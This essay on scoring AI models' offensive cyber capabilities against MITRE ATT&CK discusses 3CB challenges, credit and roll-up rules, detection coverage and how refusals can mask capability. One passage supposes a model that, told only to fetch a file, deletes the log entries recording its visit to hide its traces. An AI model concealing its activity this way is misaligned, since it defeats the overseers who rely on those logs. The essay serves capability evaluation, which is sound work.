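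Evaluators tend to build the tasks that are easiest to build rather than pick at random, and those tasks may also be the easiest to solve. On the other hand, the calculation ignores everything except the count. If an evaluator has good reason to think that two procedures need the same skills, success at one is decent evidence about the other.

### Reaching the flag by another route

3CB's challenges leave the method open, so the label records only the **intended technique**, the one the designer had in mind. The technique the model used, the **observed technique**, may be different.

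In the exfil challenge, for example, the model is meant to download a large file and compute its hash, a short string that identifies the file and serves as the flag. But a model that can run programs on the remote machine could compute the hash there and download only that string. Unless the environment blocks this, the model would pass the Exfiltration challenge without exfiltrating the file. This solution is arguably better than the intended one, but it would be poor evidence that the model can get a large stolen file out of a network.

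The sign challenge has a milder form of the problem. A model that succeeds has shown that it can sign a program so that a checker accepts it. But 3CB's table lists the challenge under Defense Evasion, and the task contains no security software to evade. Whether the signature would help an attacker avoid detection depends on the victim's software.

The flag alone doesn't show which technique the model used, so someone has to read the log of the run. 3CB's software saves as much data as possible about each run, and the team put its runs online. Anurin and colleagues analysed whole runs, and suggest that classifying each message a model sends might be even more valuable. If the log shows that the model used a different technique from the intended one, the run is evidence about the technique it used, and the intended one remains untested. Reading logs also takes judgement, since one action can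 fit several techniques.

### Easy and hard tasks with the same label

In 3CB's bashhist challenge, the model must find an administrator's password in a record of past commands. Anurin and colleagues count it among their four most difficult challenges, all of which they kept private. It is presumably difficult because the record is "exceedingly long". A ten-line record would make the task trivial without changing the technique or even the procedure. An evaluator could therefore raise or lower a model's demonstrated coverage just by changing the length of a file.

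The spearphish challenge is at the easy end because its simulated target opens every link that arrives by email. The model needs some technical competence but doesn't have to persuade anyone. Fooling a suspicious accountant trained to spot fraudulent emails would be a very different test, but it could have the same ATT&CK technique label.

Test networks also tend to lack people and software trying to stop the attack, so a model can scan every machine and guess passwords thousands of times without consequences. Models set off many alerts in MITRE's CyberLayer simulation, and GPT-6 Astra scored lower on evasion in Irregular's tests. These results suggest that a model can be much better at attacking than at hiding, and that defenders would make a difference. Neither result compares the same task with and without defenders, so they don't show how many successful attacks would fail on a defended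 network.

A small test environment also gives the model a hint that no real attacker gets, because an environment with a flag must contain some way to reach it. An intruder in a company's network has to search through thousands of irrelevant files and ordinary machines for a weakness that may not exist.

An artificial setting can also make a task harder than a real attack, because a real network may have dozens of accidental weaknesses, while a test environment may have only the one its designer planted. Many real victims are also badly defended. CISA notes that some of Volt Typhoon's victims were smaller organisations with limited cybersecurity capabilities that provided critical services to larger ones. Success in an undefended test is fairly relevant to organisations like these, but much less relevant to a bank with analysts watching its network.

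### What a failure shows

A model that fails a task may lack the skill, but it may also have refused, used the wrong format, run out of turns, or got stuck on something the label doesn't cover. 3CB's rce challenge comes under Execution, but the model first has to scan for the vulnerable service. A model that can't do the scan will fail the challenge without attempting the execution step.

Refusals are a particular problem because a model may refuse a task it can do. Anurin and colleagues acknowledge that safety filters hid the capability of OpenAI's o1 models. Refusals can also be hard to recognise. Evaluators often look for apologies, but in many of 3CB's runs the model apologised for being unable to do the task.

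How an evaluator counts refusals can change a score a great deal. Suppose a model attempts a task 20 times, refuses 12 times, succeeds 6 times and tries but fails twice. Its success rate is 30% if refusals count as failures and 75% if the evaluator leaves them out. The 30% is a better guide to what an ordinary user would get from the model, and the 75% to what someone who had found a way round the refusals would get. But the 75% comes from only eight runs, which may not be typical. It would be better still to test a version of the model without the safeguards, as AISI did with GPT-6.2 Astra.

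An evaluation can also miss a capability because of the software around the model. GPT-4o, for example, did much better on 3CB when the command format was changed. Claude 3 Opus and Qwen 2 performed more consistently across formats, and Anurin and colleagues found no straightforward reason why some models were so sensitive. Without an explanation, evaluators can't apply a standard correction to results from a poor set-up, so they have to try several set-ups.

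The 3CB team argues that only a model's best-performing set-up should count in important decisions such as regulation. But instructions full of hints can do part of the model's work for it, so 3CB lets the designer of each challenge limit what a set-up may include. Even with 80 configurations, results varied so much that the team thought it had probably not reached the limit of what each model could do.

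A failure by itself is therefore weak evidence that the model can't use the technique. The evidence is stronger if the evaluators have dealt with refusals, tried different set-ups, and checked in the logs that the model got as far as the technique.

### How MITRE measured the same problem in detection

Companies that defend networks have a similar problem. They often show their ATT&CK coverage as a heatmap, a copy of the matrix with covered techniques in green. A technique may turn green because the company has one detection rule tagged with that technique, even if the rule detects only one way of carrying it out.

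SpecterOps' *Part 13* (2024), from the security company's series on detection, argues that a single test case is not enough to evaluate detection. It uses the term "execution modalities" for the different ways in which tools carry out the same behaviour. According to MITRE Engenuity's *Methodology Overview*, its testers also carry out the same technique by different methods when they evaluate security products, to explore the depth of each product's coverage.

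MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense has tried to quantify this depth through a project called Summiting the Pyramid. The project began as an effort to make it as hard as possible for attackers to evade detection, according to the Center's *Overview*. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) describes the latest stage, which introduces a unit called an implementation, "a behaviorally distinct way of executing an ATT&CK technique". An implementation is more specific than a technique but leaves out the incidental details of a procedure, such as which group carried it out and with what settings.

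Feffer gives the example of creating a scheduled task on Windows, which an attacker can do through PowerShell, by changing the Registry (Windows' database of settings), from the command line, or with a task definition in a file. The result may be the same, but each method gives defenders different opportunities to detect it. Implementation coverage is the share of known implementations that a set of rules can detect. If a technique has eight known implementations and the rules detect two, its implementation coverage is 2/8, although a heatmap might simply show the technique in green.

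The count of eight comes from a catalogue of implementations that the researchers built from ATT&CK's technique descriptions and procedure examples and from Atomic Red Team, a public library of small tests. They used a language model to sort the material. The catalogue can miss methods that these sources don't mention, so rules that score 8/8 would detect every implementation the researchers identified, but perhaps not every one that exists.

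Feffer also describes two measures of a rule's quality. Robustness is how hard it is for an attacker to avoid or manipulate the rule's signal. A rule that looks for a particular filename isn't very robust, since the attacker can rename the file. Precision is how well the signal separates malicious activity from ordinary work. The two can conflict, because ordinary users may also constantly produce a signal that attackers can't avoid.

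The project's software reads rules in Sigma, a common format for detection rules, and calculates all three measures. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense has published two case studies on Windows security logs. In one, it examined 144 Sigma rules and concluded that their ATT&CK labels alone don't reveal the depth or quality of detection. In the other, it looked at Volt Typhoon's behaviour and found that technique coverage can be high despite gaps in implementation coverage and weaknesses in robustness and precision. The Center was applying its own measures, and both studies were limited to Windows, so they don't show how large the problem is elsewhere. But Volt Typhoon is a real group with known targets, and a company whose heatmap showed most of the group's techniques as covered might reasonably have felt safe from it.

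### What carries over to tests of AI

The idea of implementation coverage also applies to AI models. An evaluator could report that a model succeeded with two of a technique's eight known implementations, which would be much more informative than calling the technique "covered". It would also be useful to report whether the model failed with the other six or was never tested on them, because it might succeed with untested implementations.

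Another idea from the project could help with unintended routes. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Summiting the Pyramid v3.0.0* sorts detection signals into five levels, from short-lived values at the bottom to signals core to the technique or sub-technique at the top. The level just below the top holds signals core to only some implementations. Test designers can likewise ask whether the action that yields a flag is core to the technique. In the exfil challenge, computing a hash is not core to exfiltration. A flag that depended on the whole file arriving on another machine would be much harder to obtain without exfiltrating anything.

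However, the Center's catalogue divides techniques by what a defender can observe, which may not match the skill they require. Creating a scheduled task through PowerShell leaves different traces from creating one at the command line, but a competent model would probably find both easy. A model that had done only one of them would score 1/4 on Feffer's four examples, which would probably understate its ability. Conversely, searching a short command history and searching a very long one require the same implementation, although the long one is much harder to search. A catalogue for capability tests would need to divide techniques by the knowledge and effort they require, and also record conditions such as the length of the history.

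Robustness and precision don't transfer directly to evaluations of AI models, because they describe a signal that attackers try to avoid and ordinary users may also produce. The nearest equivalent to robustness is whether a model still succeeds after small changes to the task. The equivalent of a false alarm is a flag that the model captured without using the intended technique.

Gaps within a technique, like gaps between techniques, matter less to an attacker than to a defender. A model that can carry out two of a technique's eight implementations may be as dangerous as one that can carry out all eight, if one of the two works on the target.

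Measuring implementation coverage also takes more work for a model than for a set of detection rules. The Center's software can work out what a detection rule covers from the rule itself, without anyone carrying out an attack. Nobody can yet work out a model's hacking abilities from its code, so evaluators have to build a task for each implementation and run it several times. If each of the 227 techniques in ATT&CK's current Enterprise matrix had eight implementations, this would mean 1,816 tasks, compared with 3CB's 15. An evaluator who has time for 40 tasks could test 40 techniques in one way each or ten techniques in four ways each. The second option covers a quarter as many techniques but gives much better grounds for saying whether the model can perform them.

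## What happens when one action fits several techniques?

Even an evaluator who knows from the log exactly what the model did may find that the action fits two or three ATT&CK entries. ATT&CK allows this overlap by design, and it does defenders little harm because each extra label suggests another way to catch the intruder. It causes more trouble in a coverage score, where someone has to decide how much credit each label gets, and different choices can give the same run quite different scores.

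### Why the entries overlap

Suppose malware on a victim's computer receives orders from the attacker over HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages, but through port 8088 instead of the usual port 80. (Ports are numbered channels for network connections.) Strom and colleagues put this traffic under both Non-Standard Port and Web Protocols, a sub-technique of Application Layer Protocol. The two labels describe different technical aspects of one connection, and they point defenders to different data and countermeasures. Strom and colleagues also say that an analyst should label a technique only if the source states it or the attack could not have happened in any other way. If a report mentions only HTTP, for example, the analyst shouldn't assume port 80.

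MITRE's stock example, the theft of credentials from LSASS, gets three labels: PowerShell, Process Injection and LSASS Memory. The port and the protocol came together in one connection, but here the attacker could get PowerShell running and then fail at the injection, which matters for scoring.

Sometimes the label depends on the attacker's purpose. The same command to delete files could be File Deletion if the intruder wants to avoid detection, or Data Destruction if the intruder wants to ruin the victim's data. File Deletion came under Defense Evasion when Strom and colleagues wrote, and Data Destruction comes under Impact.

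The technique Valid Accounts (the use of real login details) appears under four tactics, according to Cyentia's *Multi-Source Analysis of Top MITRE ATT&CK Techniques*. If a model logs in once with a stolen password, an evaluator charting its coverage could mark a cell in four columns of the matrix, although the model probably used the login for only one purpose. ATT&CK lists the tactics a technique can serve, so the evaluator has to work out from the run what the model achieved.

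With so much overlap, competent people label the same thing differently. Virkud and colleagues looked at 37 threats, such as particular pieces of malware, that at least two security products had detection rules for. Vendors chose labels in "equally-valid but inconsistent ways", so an analyst could reach different conclusions about a threat depending on the product. For example, one product's rule looks for email traffic on port 26, which a family of malware uses to receive commands. The vendor labelled the rule Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol, but by the reasoning of MITRE's web example, Non-Standard Port would fit too. Despite the inconsistent labelling, the three commercial products in the study covered similar shares of techniques, between 48% and 55%.

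AI labellers also disagree about mappings. *Multi-LLM Consensus Framework for Evaluating Banking-Sector NIDS Dataset Coverage of MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) used several language models to map collections of network traffic to techniques. The models split two against two on 34 mappings for one collection, mainly because its labels described whole campaigns. They split on 12 and 11 mappings for two others, typically where techniques look alike on the network. For example, both Application Layer Protocol and the theft of data over a command channel can use HTTP. The framework counted such ties as indirect coverage, but it dropped 12 techniques, 17.6% of its starting list, because the models couldn't agree whether there was indirect coverage or none. A rule for settling disagreements can therefore change both the numerator and the denominator of a coverage score.

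### Whose purpose counts?

Analysts usually have to infer a real intruder's purpose. This should be easier in an evaluation, where someone wrote the model's instructions, although any particular step may have a different purpose from the one in those instructions.

Take 3CB's deface challenge, in which the model has to alter a website as requested. Web designers do this every day. The challenge comes under Impact because, in the scenario, the request comes from an attacker. If the model already has the access it needs, the tactic label describes the scenario and adds nothing about the model's ability. An evaluator could turn the same task into routine maintenance by changing a sentence of the instructions. (The model might then be less likely to refuse, but that would be a difference in willingness.)

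The label is more informative if the model chose the step itself. Suppose a model is told only to fetch a file from a server, but after doing so it also deletes the log entries that recorded its visit. It has shown that it can recognise its own traces and remove them unprompted, which is more than the ability to delete a file. But if it deleted the logs because the disk was full and its tools had stopped working, it would be a mistake to label this an attempt to hide.

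The model's written reasoning may help to tell these cases apart, but it isn't always a complete or accurate account of why the model acted. Its actions are a useful check. A model that removes only the entries about itself is probably concealing its activity, while one that deletes the largest files first is probably freeing space. Evaluators can ask what a step contributed to the attack, and apply that test to every model, without settling whether models have purposes.

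Even this test can leave two reasonable answers. In 3CB's sign challenge, the signature prepares a tool for later use and also helps it get past a check, which may explain the challenge's inconsistent labels.

### The research on ambiguous techniques

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense has studied a related problem, in which a defender can see what happened but not whether it was an attack. *Ambiguous Techniques* (Feffer, Cunningham and Sundar, 2025) defines an ambiguous technique as one "whose observable characteristics are insufficient to determine intent", such as looking up a machine's network settings. The Center's *Ambiguous Techniques Overview* sets the standard of proof at a "preponderance of certainty" that the intent is malicious.

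The project's answer is to collect context. Feffer and colleagues distinguish three kinds:

- peripheral context, which is outside intelligence about who might attack the organisation
- chain context, which is the other techniques seen before, during or after the action
- technique context, which is the detail of the action itself: who did it, with what, when and where

Defenders can combine several weak signals. If they know a particular attacker's sequence, they can raise an alarm only when every step appears. If they have only a general idea of the attacker's behaviour, they can raise one when enough suspicious actions involve the same user or machine. A search for system information or for shared folders is weak evidence of an attack, but both searches on one account may be stronger evidence.

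In the project's second phase, Cunningham and Feffer (*Context to Confidence*, 2026) looked for the minimum telemetry defenders need for this, meaning the smallest set of log sources and fields that still supports good detection. They started from the data listed on a technique's ATT&CK page, found the logs that record it, and checked which of these logs public detection rules already use. To qualify, a log must contain what a defender needs to tell malicious from benign activity, and be detailed, prompt and robust enough to justify the cost of collecting it.

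The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Telemetry Confidence Scoring* helps defenders choose between logs by giving each a confidence score based on six metrics. Fidelity, noise and timeliness describe the log itself, while robustness, coverage and context depend on the technique. Fidelity is rated from 1 to 4 and the others from 1 to 5. The technique-dependent ratings are averaged over the relevant techniques, then added to the other three. Without the optional seventh metric, cost, a log can score between 6 and 29. For Scheduled Task/Job, records of Registry and file changes score highest, and basic records of which programs started score lower.

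The name "confidence score" could mislead someone who wants to use the score in an AI evaluation. A high score means that a log is worth collecting. It isn't the probability that an action was malicious or that an ATT&CK label is correct.

The problem also changes in an evaluation because the evaluator knows that the model carried out the attack. The evaluator mostly no longer has to decide whether an action was malicious or benign, but still has to choose between several malicious labels. Chain context helps with that too, as in the example of the deleted logs. Evaluators also need their own version of minimum telemetry, because a record of the commands a model typed may not show what those commands caused.

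### Labels set in advance and labels read from the log

The designer of a task can label it with techniques before any model attempts it, or someone can label each run afterwards from its log. With the designer's labels, every model's coverage is measured against the same list of techniques, but a model may succeed without using the technique on the label. Labels from the log describe what the model did, but they vary with who reads the log and how many labels that person tends to give.

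*A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (Lupinacci, Blefari and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how far the two agree. The researchers ran 347 Linux tests from Atomic Red Team, a public library of small tests. Each test consists of two to thirty actions but has only one official technique. They recorded activity in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and removed the technique IDs from the commands. They then gave language models a condensed graph of what had run and asked for the five most likely techniques.

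The researchers asked for five guesses because judging a model on one would often be unfair. For example, bringing a tool into a network and sending data out of it are different techniques, but attackers often use much the same programs for both. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 included the official technique in its five guesses 90.9% of the time and the exact sub-technique 74.8%. The best model the researchers ran on their own machines scored 66.6% and 46.3%.

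Even with five guesses, a strong model missed the designer's label in about one test in eleven. Some of these misses were presumably mistakes, but in others the model may have named techniques that also applied. The study can't separate the two because it counts only one technique as correct for each test, a limitation that Lupinacci and colleagues list.

Each test began with a single command, which set off 24 program executions on average, so a record of typed commands would have missed most of the activity. Of the 347 tests, 181 failed to complete, but the models recognised the technique in these almost as often as in the successful ones. The average gap was about 4 percentage points, though it was 11 points for exact sub-techniques. A technique can therefore be recognisable in a log even when the attack failed. An evaluator who labels runs from their logs has to record separately whether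 each technique worked, or the coverage score will count failed attempts as evidence of ability.

Labelling techniques from logs can also give an inefficient attacker higher coverage than an efficient one, if every tag counts. In MITRE's CyberLayer simulation, one model took about four times as many steps as another to reach the objective, so a labeller would have many more of its actions to tag.

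A strict labelling rule reduces this problem. *TGCM* (2026), a study of attack records in which several techniques are mixed together, assigns a technique to a common operation, such as reading a file, only if other evidence ties the operation to the attack. This rule will miss some techniques the attacker used, but for a claim about what a model can do, a missing label is usually a smaller error than a false one.

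### Three ways to share out the credit

Suppose a model solves one task by carrying out the credential theft MITRE describes, and an evaluator confirms all three techniques from the log. The evaluator could score the result in at least three ways.

| Credit rule | PowerShell | Process Injection | LSASS Memory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit to each label | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Equal shares | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
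| Main label only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Full credit makes sense for a success, since the model did all three things. But it lets an evaluator raise a score by adding labels. If one model solves this task and another solves a task with a single label, the first gets three times as much credit, even if the second task was harder.

Full credit also works badly for failures, because a failed task shows only that at least one step didn't work, yet it counts against every technique. Suppose the model succeeds at each of the three steps 90% of the time, independently of the others. It will complete the whole task about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and the evaluator will report 73% for each technique instead of 90%.

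Splitting one point per solved task equally among its techniques keeps the total equal to the number of tasks solved, so extra labels can't inflate it. But if a task has three labels, a model that ran PowerShell gets a third of a point for it, and that fraction has no clear meaning. If the threshold for demonstrated coverage is one full point, the model has demonstrated none of the three techniques. Adding a fourth label would cut each share to a quarter, even though the model did nothing different.

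The simplest rule is to give each action one main label, which is roughly how 3CB and Atomic Red Team work. When a technique involves steps that resemble other techniques, MITRE's curators similarly focus on what distinguishes it. For the credential theft, the obvious label is LSASS Memory. But using only that label leaves out the evidence about PowerShell and Process Injection, so a reader might conclude that nobody had tested them.

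*Rule-ATT&CK Mapper (RAM)* (2025), which used language models to label detection rules, found that a technique's importance to a rule depended on the user's perspective. A defender who controls which ports are open might consider Non-Standard Port the main label for the traffic on port 8088, while one who inspects web traffic might choose Web Protocols.

Full credit, confirmed from the log, is the best of the three rules for finding out whether a model has ever carried out a technique. Main labels are better for counting the separate tests in a suite. Equal shares are harder to justify because they serve neither purpose well.

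### When every task needs scripting

Hacking agents work largely by running commands and short programs. ATT&CK covers this under Command and Scripting Interpreter, so a labeller could attach that technique to almost any task. Suppose a suite has 20 tasks, each needing scripting and one other technique that no other task uses. If each task counts fully towards both of its techniques, the suite has 40 labels spread over 21 techniques. Scripting has 20 tests and every other technique has one, but the average of about 1.9 tests per technique suggests modest repetition across the suite.

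On a heatmap shaded by number of tests, scripting would look thoroughly tested even if all 20 tasks called for the same few simple scripts on the same kind of machine. Such tasks would show very little about whether the model could run its code on a computer that restricts scripting. If the model solves 12 tasks, the evaluator will report 60% for scripting, although the model may have written good scripts in the other 8 and failed for other reasons.

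*CRAKEN* (2025) shows how hard such figures are to interpret. It tests an AI agent, also called CRAKEN, on capture-the-flag challenges, and its results use technique labels that the developers of an earlier agent, D-CIPHER, had assigned to a public set of challenges. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CRAKEN solved two of the 15 challenges labelled as scripting. This is weak evidence that the agent was poor at scripting, because it very probably ran scripts in many challenges without the label too, and the 13 failures may have had little to do with scripting.

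*CRAKEN* also claims an advantage over D-CIPHER and another agent, EnIGMA, across all techniques. Its table shows several ties, however, and for Weaken Encryption, D-CIPHER solved two challenges and CRAKEN solved one. With numbers this small, a single challenge can change the ranking for a technique, and a challenge with several labels can change the rankings for several techniques at once.

Detection rules are also spread unevenly across techniques. In the products that Virkud and colleagues studied, scripting was among the ten techniques with the most rules, and one product had 142 rules for a technique that disguises malicious code behind trusted system programs. Around a tenth of techniques had one rule.

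Results for techniques that share tasks are also not independent. Suppose ten tasks all have the same three labels and a model solves eight. The evaluator can report 8 out of 10 for each technique, and a careless reader might add these up to 24 successes in 30 tests. By the usual calculation, 24 out of 30 would put the true success rate between about 61% and 92%, with 95% confidence. But there were only ten tests, and eight successes in ten give a much wider range, from about 44% to 97%. A bug in one task would affect the scores for all three techniques, and a new model that solves one more task would appear to have improved at all three.

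Giving each task a single label prevents this double counting, but results for different techniques may still share a cause. All of 3CB's challenges run in a terminal, so an unsuitable command format could lower a model's results for many techniques at once. Labels can also correlate with difficulty. In *CritBench*, the easier tasks about electricity substations are mostly discovery and collection, and the harder ones are mostly impact and evasion. A model that does badly on impact there may just do badly on hard tasks.

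### Does publishing every label solve the problem?

Multiple labels add information, and an evaluator who publishes all of them for each task largely avoids misleading readers. In the suite of 20, readers could then see that scripting's 12 successes are the same 12 that the other techniques share, and they could apply whichever credit rule they preferred. If the evaluator published only main labels, nobody could recover the rest without going back to the logs.

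But even a full list of the labels someone assigned can omit techniques that apply. *Rule-ATT&CK Mapper (RAM)* describes a detection rule that looks for large numbers of locked accounts, a common sign of password guessing, but the dataset's labels for that rule didn't include Brute Force. Labels can also be wrong. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of public collections of detection rules, points out that rule writers supply their own ATT&CK tags and that no process checks them. One rule detects failed attempts to open the database of Windows services but is tagged Application Window Discovery, which is a different behaviour. The study checks a sample of tags by hand and reports the error rate, and evaluators of AI models could do the same for their tasks.

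Even if the evaluator publishes the labels, the headline number still depends on the credit rule, and many readers will see only that number. Failures are no easier to interpret either. If a model fails the credential-theft task and gets a zero for each of the three labels, the reader can't tell whether the problem was PowerShell, the injection or reading the memory. To show that, the evaluator would have to publish a result for each step.

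## How do parent techniques and sub-techniques distort a coverage score?

Even if every task had one undisputed label, an evaluator would still need a **roll-up rule**, which turns results on sub-techniques into one result for their parent technique. For example, if a model can steal passwords from LSASS memory but not from the Security Account Manager, the rule determines whether it has passed OS Credential Dumping. MITRE has no official rule because it didn't design the hierarchy for scoring attackers. Evaluators therefore have to choose their own, and different rules can give very different scores for the same results.

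### Four scores from one set of results

A hypothetical catalogue has three techniques. Technique A has eight sub-techniques, and the model solves seven. Technique B has no sub-techniques, and the model fails it. Technique C has two sub-techniques, and the model fails both.

Let n be the number of lowest-level entries in a technique's family, and s the number of those entries that the model solves. A technique with no sub-techniques is a family of one, so B has n = 1 and s = 0.

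| Roll-up rule | Formula | A | B | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any child | Share of techniques with s ≥ 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 = 33% |
| All children | Share of techniques with s = n | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0/3 = 0% |
| Mean of children | Average of s/n across techniques | 7/8 | 0 | 0 | 0.875/3 = 29% |
| Flat count | Total of s divided by total of n | 7 of 8 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 2 | 7/11 = 64% |

The flat count ignores parent techniques and counts each lowest-level entry separately, so A makes up eight elevenths of the score.

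The all-children score never exceeds the mean, which never exceeds the any-child score. The flat count can fall above, below or between them. Suppose a second model fails all eight of A's children but solves B and both of C's. It scores 67% under each of the first three rules and 27% on the flat count. It beats the first model under three rules and loses badly under the fourth, so an evaluator who picked the rule after seeing the results could choose which model ranked higher.

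The any-child rule favours large families. If a model has a 20% chance of solving each task, independently of the others, it has a 20% chance of passing a childless technique but an 83% chance of passing one with eight children, because it gets eight tries. The all-children rule has the opposite bias. A model that solves each task 90% of the time would pass a childless technique 90% of the time but an eight-child technique only 43% of the time. The mean avoids both biases, because the expected value of s/n doesn't depend on the size of the family. In practice the biases are probably smaller, since related sub-techniques often need similar skills and a model will tend to pass or fail them together.

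The any-child rule supports the claim that a model can carry out a technique in at least one way, which may be all an attacker needs. The all-children rule supports the much stronger claim that the model can carry out every variant ATT&CK lists. The mean of 29% is the average share of variants solved per technique, but readers will probably mistake it for the share of techniques the model can perform.

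In the example every child had a task, but in real evaluations most don't. If an evaluator tests only one of A's eight children and the model solves it, A's mean is 1 when the evaluator leaves out the untested children and 1/8 when they count as failures. Defenders face the same choice when they colour in the matrix with the Navigator, MITRE's free tool. *Gap Analysis with MITRE Navigator* includes a template that averages the scores with the option to count unscored entries switched off, so one perfect child and seven untested ones would give a perfect average.

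### Why some families are so much larger than others

Some techniques have more than eight sub-techniques. Y-Security's *T1055.012 Process Hollowing*, a copy of an earlier ATT&CK entry, lists 12 for Process Injection. Two-Factor Authentication Interception had none when Strom and colleagues wrote. A flat count would therefore give Process Injection twelve times the weight of Two-Factor Authentication Interception, though nobody has shown that it is twelve times as difficult or as harmful.

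The twelve variants are also closely related. According to Strom and colleagues, in most forms of process injection the attacker's program gets access to a harmless program, loads code into it and makes it run that code. A model that can do this in one way is more likely to manage the others. Twelve passes in this family are probably much weaker evidence of broad ability than twelve passes on unrelated techniques.

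MITRE's curators divide entries partly by how defenders detect and prevent them. In version 18, from October 2025, MITRE counted as many detection strategies as entries, with 691 strategies for 216 Enterprise techniques and 475 sub-techniques. For example, Process Hollowing, a sub-technique of Process Injection, has its own page, MITRE's *Detection Strategy for Process Hollowing on Windows* (2025), which lists the log sources to watch. The totals are still nearly equal in version 20, at 703 strategies for 706 entries. As with implementations, entries that leave different traces in the logs may be equally easy for an AI model.

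MITRE also splits some techniques by operating system, and many sub-techniques apply to only one platform. But it chose not to divide the local, domain and default accounts under Valid Accounts into Windows, macOS and Linux versions, because that would have repeated the same few entries. Doing so would have turned three sub-techniques into nine, and a model that can log in with a stolen password would have gained up to six more passes on a flat count without any new ability. Command and Control techniques also tend not to be split by platform, because network traffic looks much the same whichever system sends it.

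Counting sub-techniques can also change which tactic is larger. Infosec Institute's *MITRE ATT&CK framework techniques, sub-techniques & procedures* describes an older version of the catalogue in which Discovery had 25 techniques and Privilege Escalation had 12, but Privilege Escalation was larger once sub-techniques were included. An evaluator who allocated tasks in proportion to tactic size would therefore give Discovery more tasks if they counted only parent techniques, and Privilege Escalation more if they included sub-techniques.

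ATT&CK's curators can themselves divide a technique too finely. In version 17, they merged two sub-techniques about DLLs, the shared code libraries that Windows programs load. Robertson and Pennington explain that the two overlapped and that people frequently confused them. A model that could do both would have had two passes before the merger but only one afterwards.

Techniques without sub-techniques need their own scoring rule, because they have no sub-technique scores to combine. Under the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Scoring Rubric*, which is used to rate how well the security features of platforms such as Amazon's cloud counter attacks, analysts score such a technique against the behaviour in its own description. An evaluator of AI models can do the same by giving the technique its own task, as in the worked example. But B's result then depends on a single task, while A's depends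 on eight.

### What children don't inherit

In ATT&CK, a sub-technique is a kind of its parent technique but doesn't have to serve all the same tactics. Strom and colleagues gave the example of Process Hollowing, in which an attacker starts a harmless program in a suspended state and replaces its contents with malicious code. The parent technique, Process Injection, came under both Defense Evasion and Privilege Escalation, but they wrote that Process Hollowing served only Defense Evasion.

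That example no longer holds. The security company Glexia, using data from version 19.1, lists Process Hollowing under both Privilege Escalation and Stealth. Stealth is one of the two tactics that replaced Defense Evasion in April 2026. Y-Security's copy of an earlier entry also lists two tactics, so the change came before that reorganisation. Yet MITRE's *Process Injection* (2020), last modified in May 2026, still describes the behaviour as one that "will likely not result in elevated privileges", because the new process inherits the rights of the program that started it. An evaluator relying only on the tactic tags could credit a model with Privilege Escalation for a run in which it gained no privileges.

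The any-child rule, under which a parent technique passes if any of its sub-techniques does, can cause errors in a matrix. According to Strom and colleagues, all the ways of scheduling a task can help an attacker keep a foothold, but only some can also raise the attacker's privileges. Suppose a model passes a sub-technique of Scheduled Task/Job that serves only Persistence. The parent then passes too, and if the evaluator colours it green wherever it appears in the matrix, the model gets credit under Privilege Escalation for a sub-technique that doesn't serve that tactic. The evaluator can avoid this by scoring the parent separately under each tactic, counting only the sub-techniques that serve that tactic.

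The records of real attacks don't pass from child to parent either. Because the curators file a case at one level only, a group that stole passwords from LSASS memory need not appear on the page for OS Credential Dumping, although it plainly dumped credentials. Someone who counts the groups on the parent's page will get too low a number. Adding up the groups on the parent's and children's pages can give too high a number, because a group that used two of the sub-techniques appears twice. The correct method is to combine the lists and count each group once. (Advice on prevention and data sources does pass upwards, from sub-technique to technique.)

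### Finding contradictions in the results

A **hierarchy violation** is a set of labels or results that contradicts the parent-child structure. Anyone who has used a sub-technique has used its parent, so a list of labels that marks T1003.001 as present and T1003 as absent contradicts itself. ATT&CK's own case records, read literally, contain many such contradictions because of the filing rule. These are harmless if users know to add the parent. But if an evaluator publishes a yes or no for every entry, readers can't tell whether "no" for a parent means that nobody saw the behaviour or that the evidence is under one of its sub-techniques.

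A parent technique can validly be marked present when all its sub-techniques are marked absent. The log may be too vague to show which sub-technique applies, or the model may have found a way to steal credentials that no existing sub-technique describes.

Whether a parent's test result contradicts its children's results depends on the roll-up rule, so readers can't check the table unless the evaluator has published that rule. Under the any-child rule, a parent can't fail if one of its children passes. Under the all-children rule it can, but it can't pass if any child fails. Under the mean rule, the parent's score must equal the average of its children's scores.

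Scoring gets more confusing when the parent technique has a task of its own. A model might pass a task labelled T1003.001 and fail another labelled T1003. The failure shows only that the model couldn't dump credentials in the way that task required, so it doesn't cancel the success. If "passed T1003" means that the model can perform the technique in at least one way, T1003 should count as passed, and the evaluator should report the failure separately.

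The structure of MITRE's data makes violations easy to look for. MITRE's *ATT&CK Specification Overview* describes a flag that marks an entry as a sub-technique or not, and an explicit link, "subtechnique-of", from each child to its parent. MITRE's rules for valid data include a check that the parent exists. In strict mode, the software stops at any invalid entry, and in relaxed mode it logs the error and carries on. This only checks the catalogue, so an evaluator needs a few similar checks for the results:

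1. Look up every sub-technique and its parent in the version of ATT&CK used, and flag any that are missing.
2. Recalculate each parent's result from its children and compare it with the published one.
3. Compare the tactics credited for each result with the sub-technique's own tactics.
4. Where the results count attackers or models, check that the parent's count is at least as high as that of every child, and no higher than the number studied.

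An outsider can often do the last check from a published summary.

### Three published numbers

3CB's total of 637 adds sub-techniques to techniques, so it counts Process Injection 13 times, once for itself and once for each of its 12 sub-techniques, but counts a technique without sub-techniques only once. The score also depends on whether success on a sub-technique counts for its parent too. With both levels counted, the small catalogue above would have 13 entries. The first model would score 8/13 (62%) if A passed under the any-child rule, and 7/13 (54%) under the all-children rule.

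If each of 3CB's 15 tasks tested a different sub-technique with a different parent, and each also counted towards the parent, the tasks would cover 30 of the 637 entries instead of 15. Coverage would double from 2.4% to 4.7% without any new tasks, though the absolute increase would be small.

3CB is also inconsistent about the level its labels refer to. Anurin and colleagues describe each challenge as covering a technique, but in one diagram caption they describe the challenges as based on sub-techniques. They label the sshhijack challenge T1563, the technique of taking over remote sessions, although the task involves only SSH, one way of connecting to a remote machine. Giving a narrow task its parent's ID has the same effect as an any-child roll-up, and readers may not notice it because no sub-technique appears in the results.

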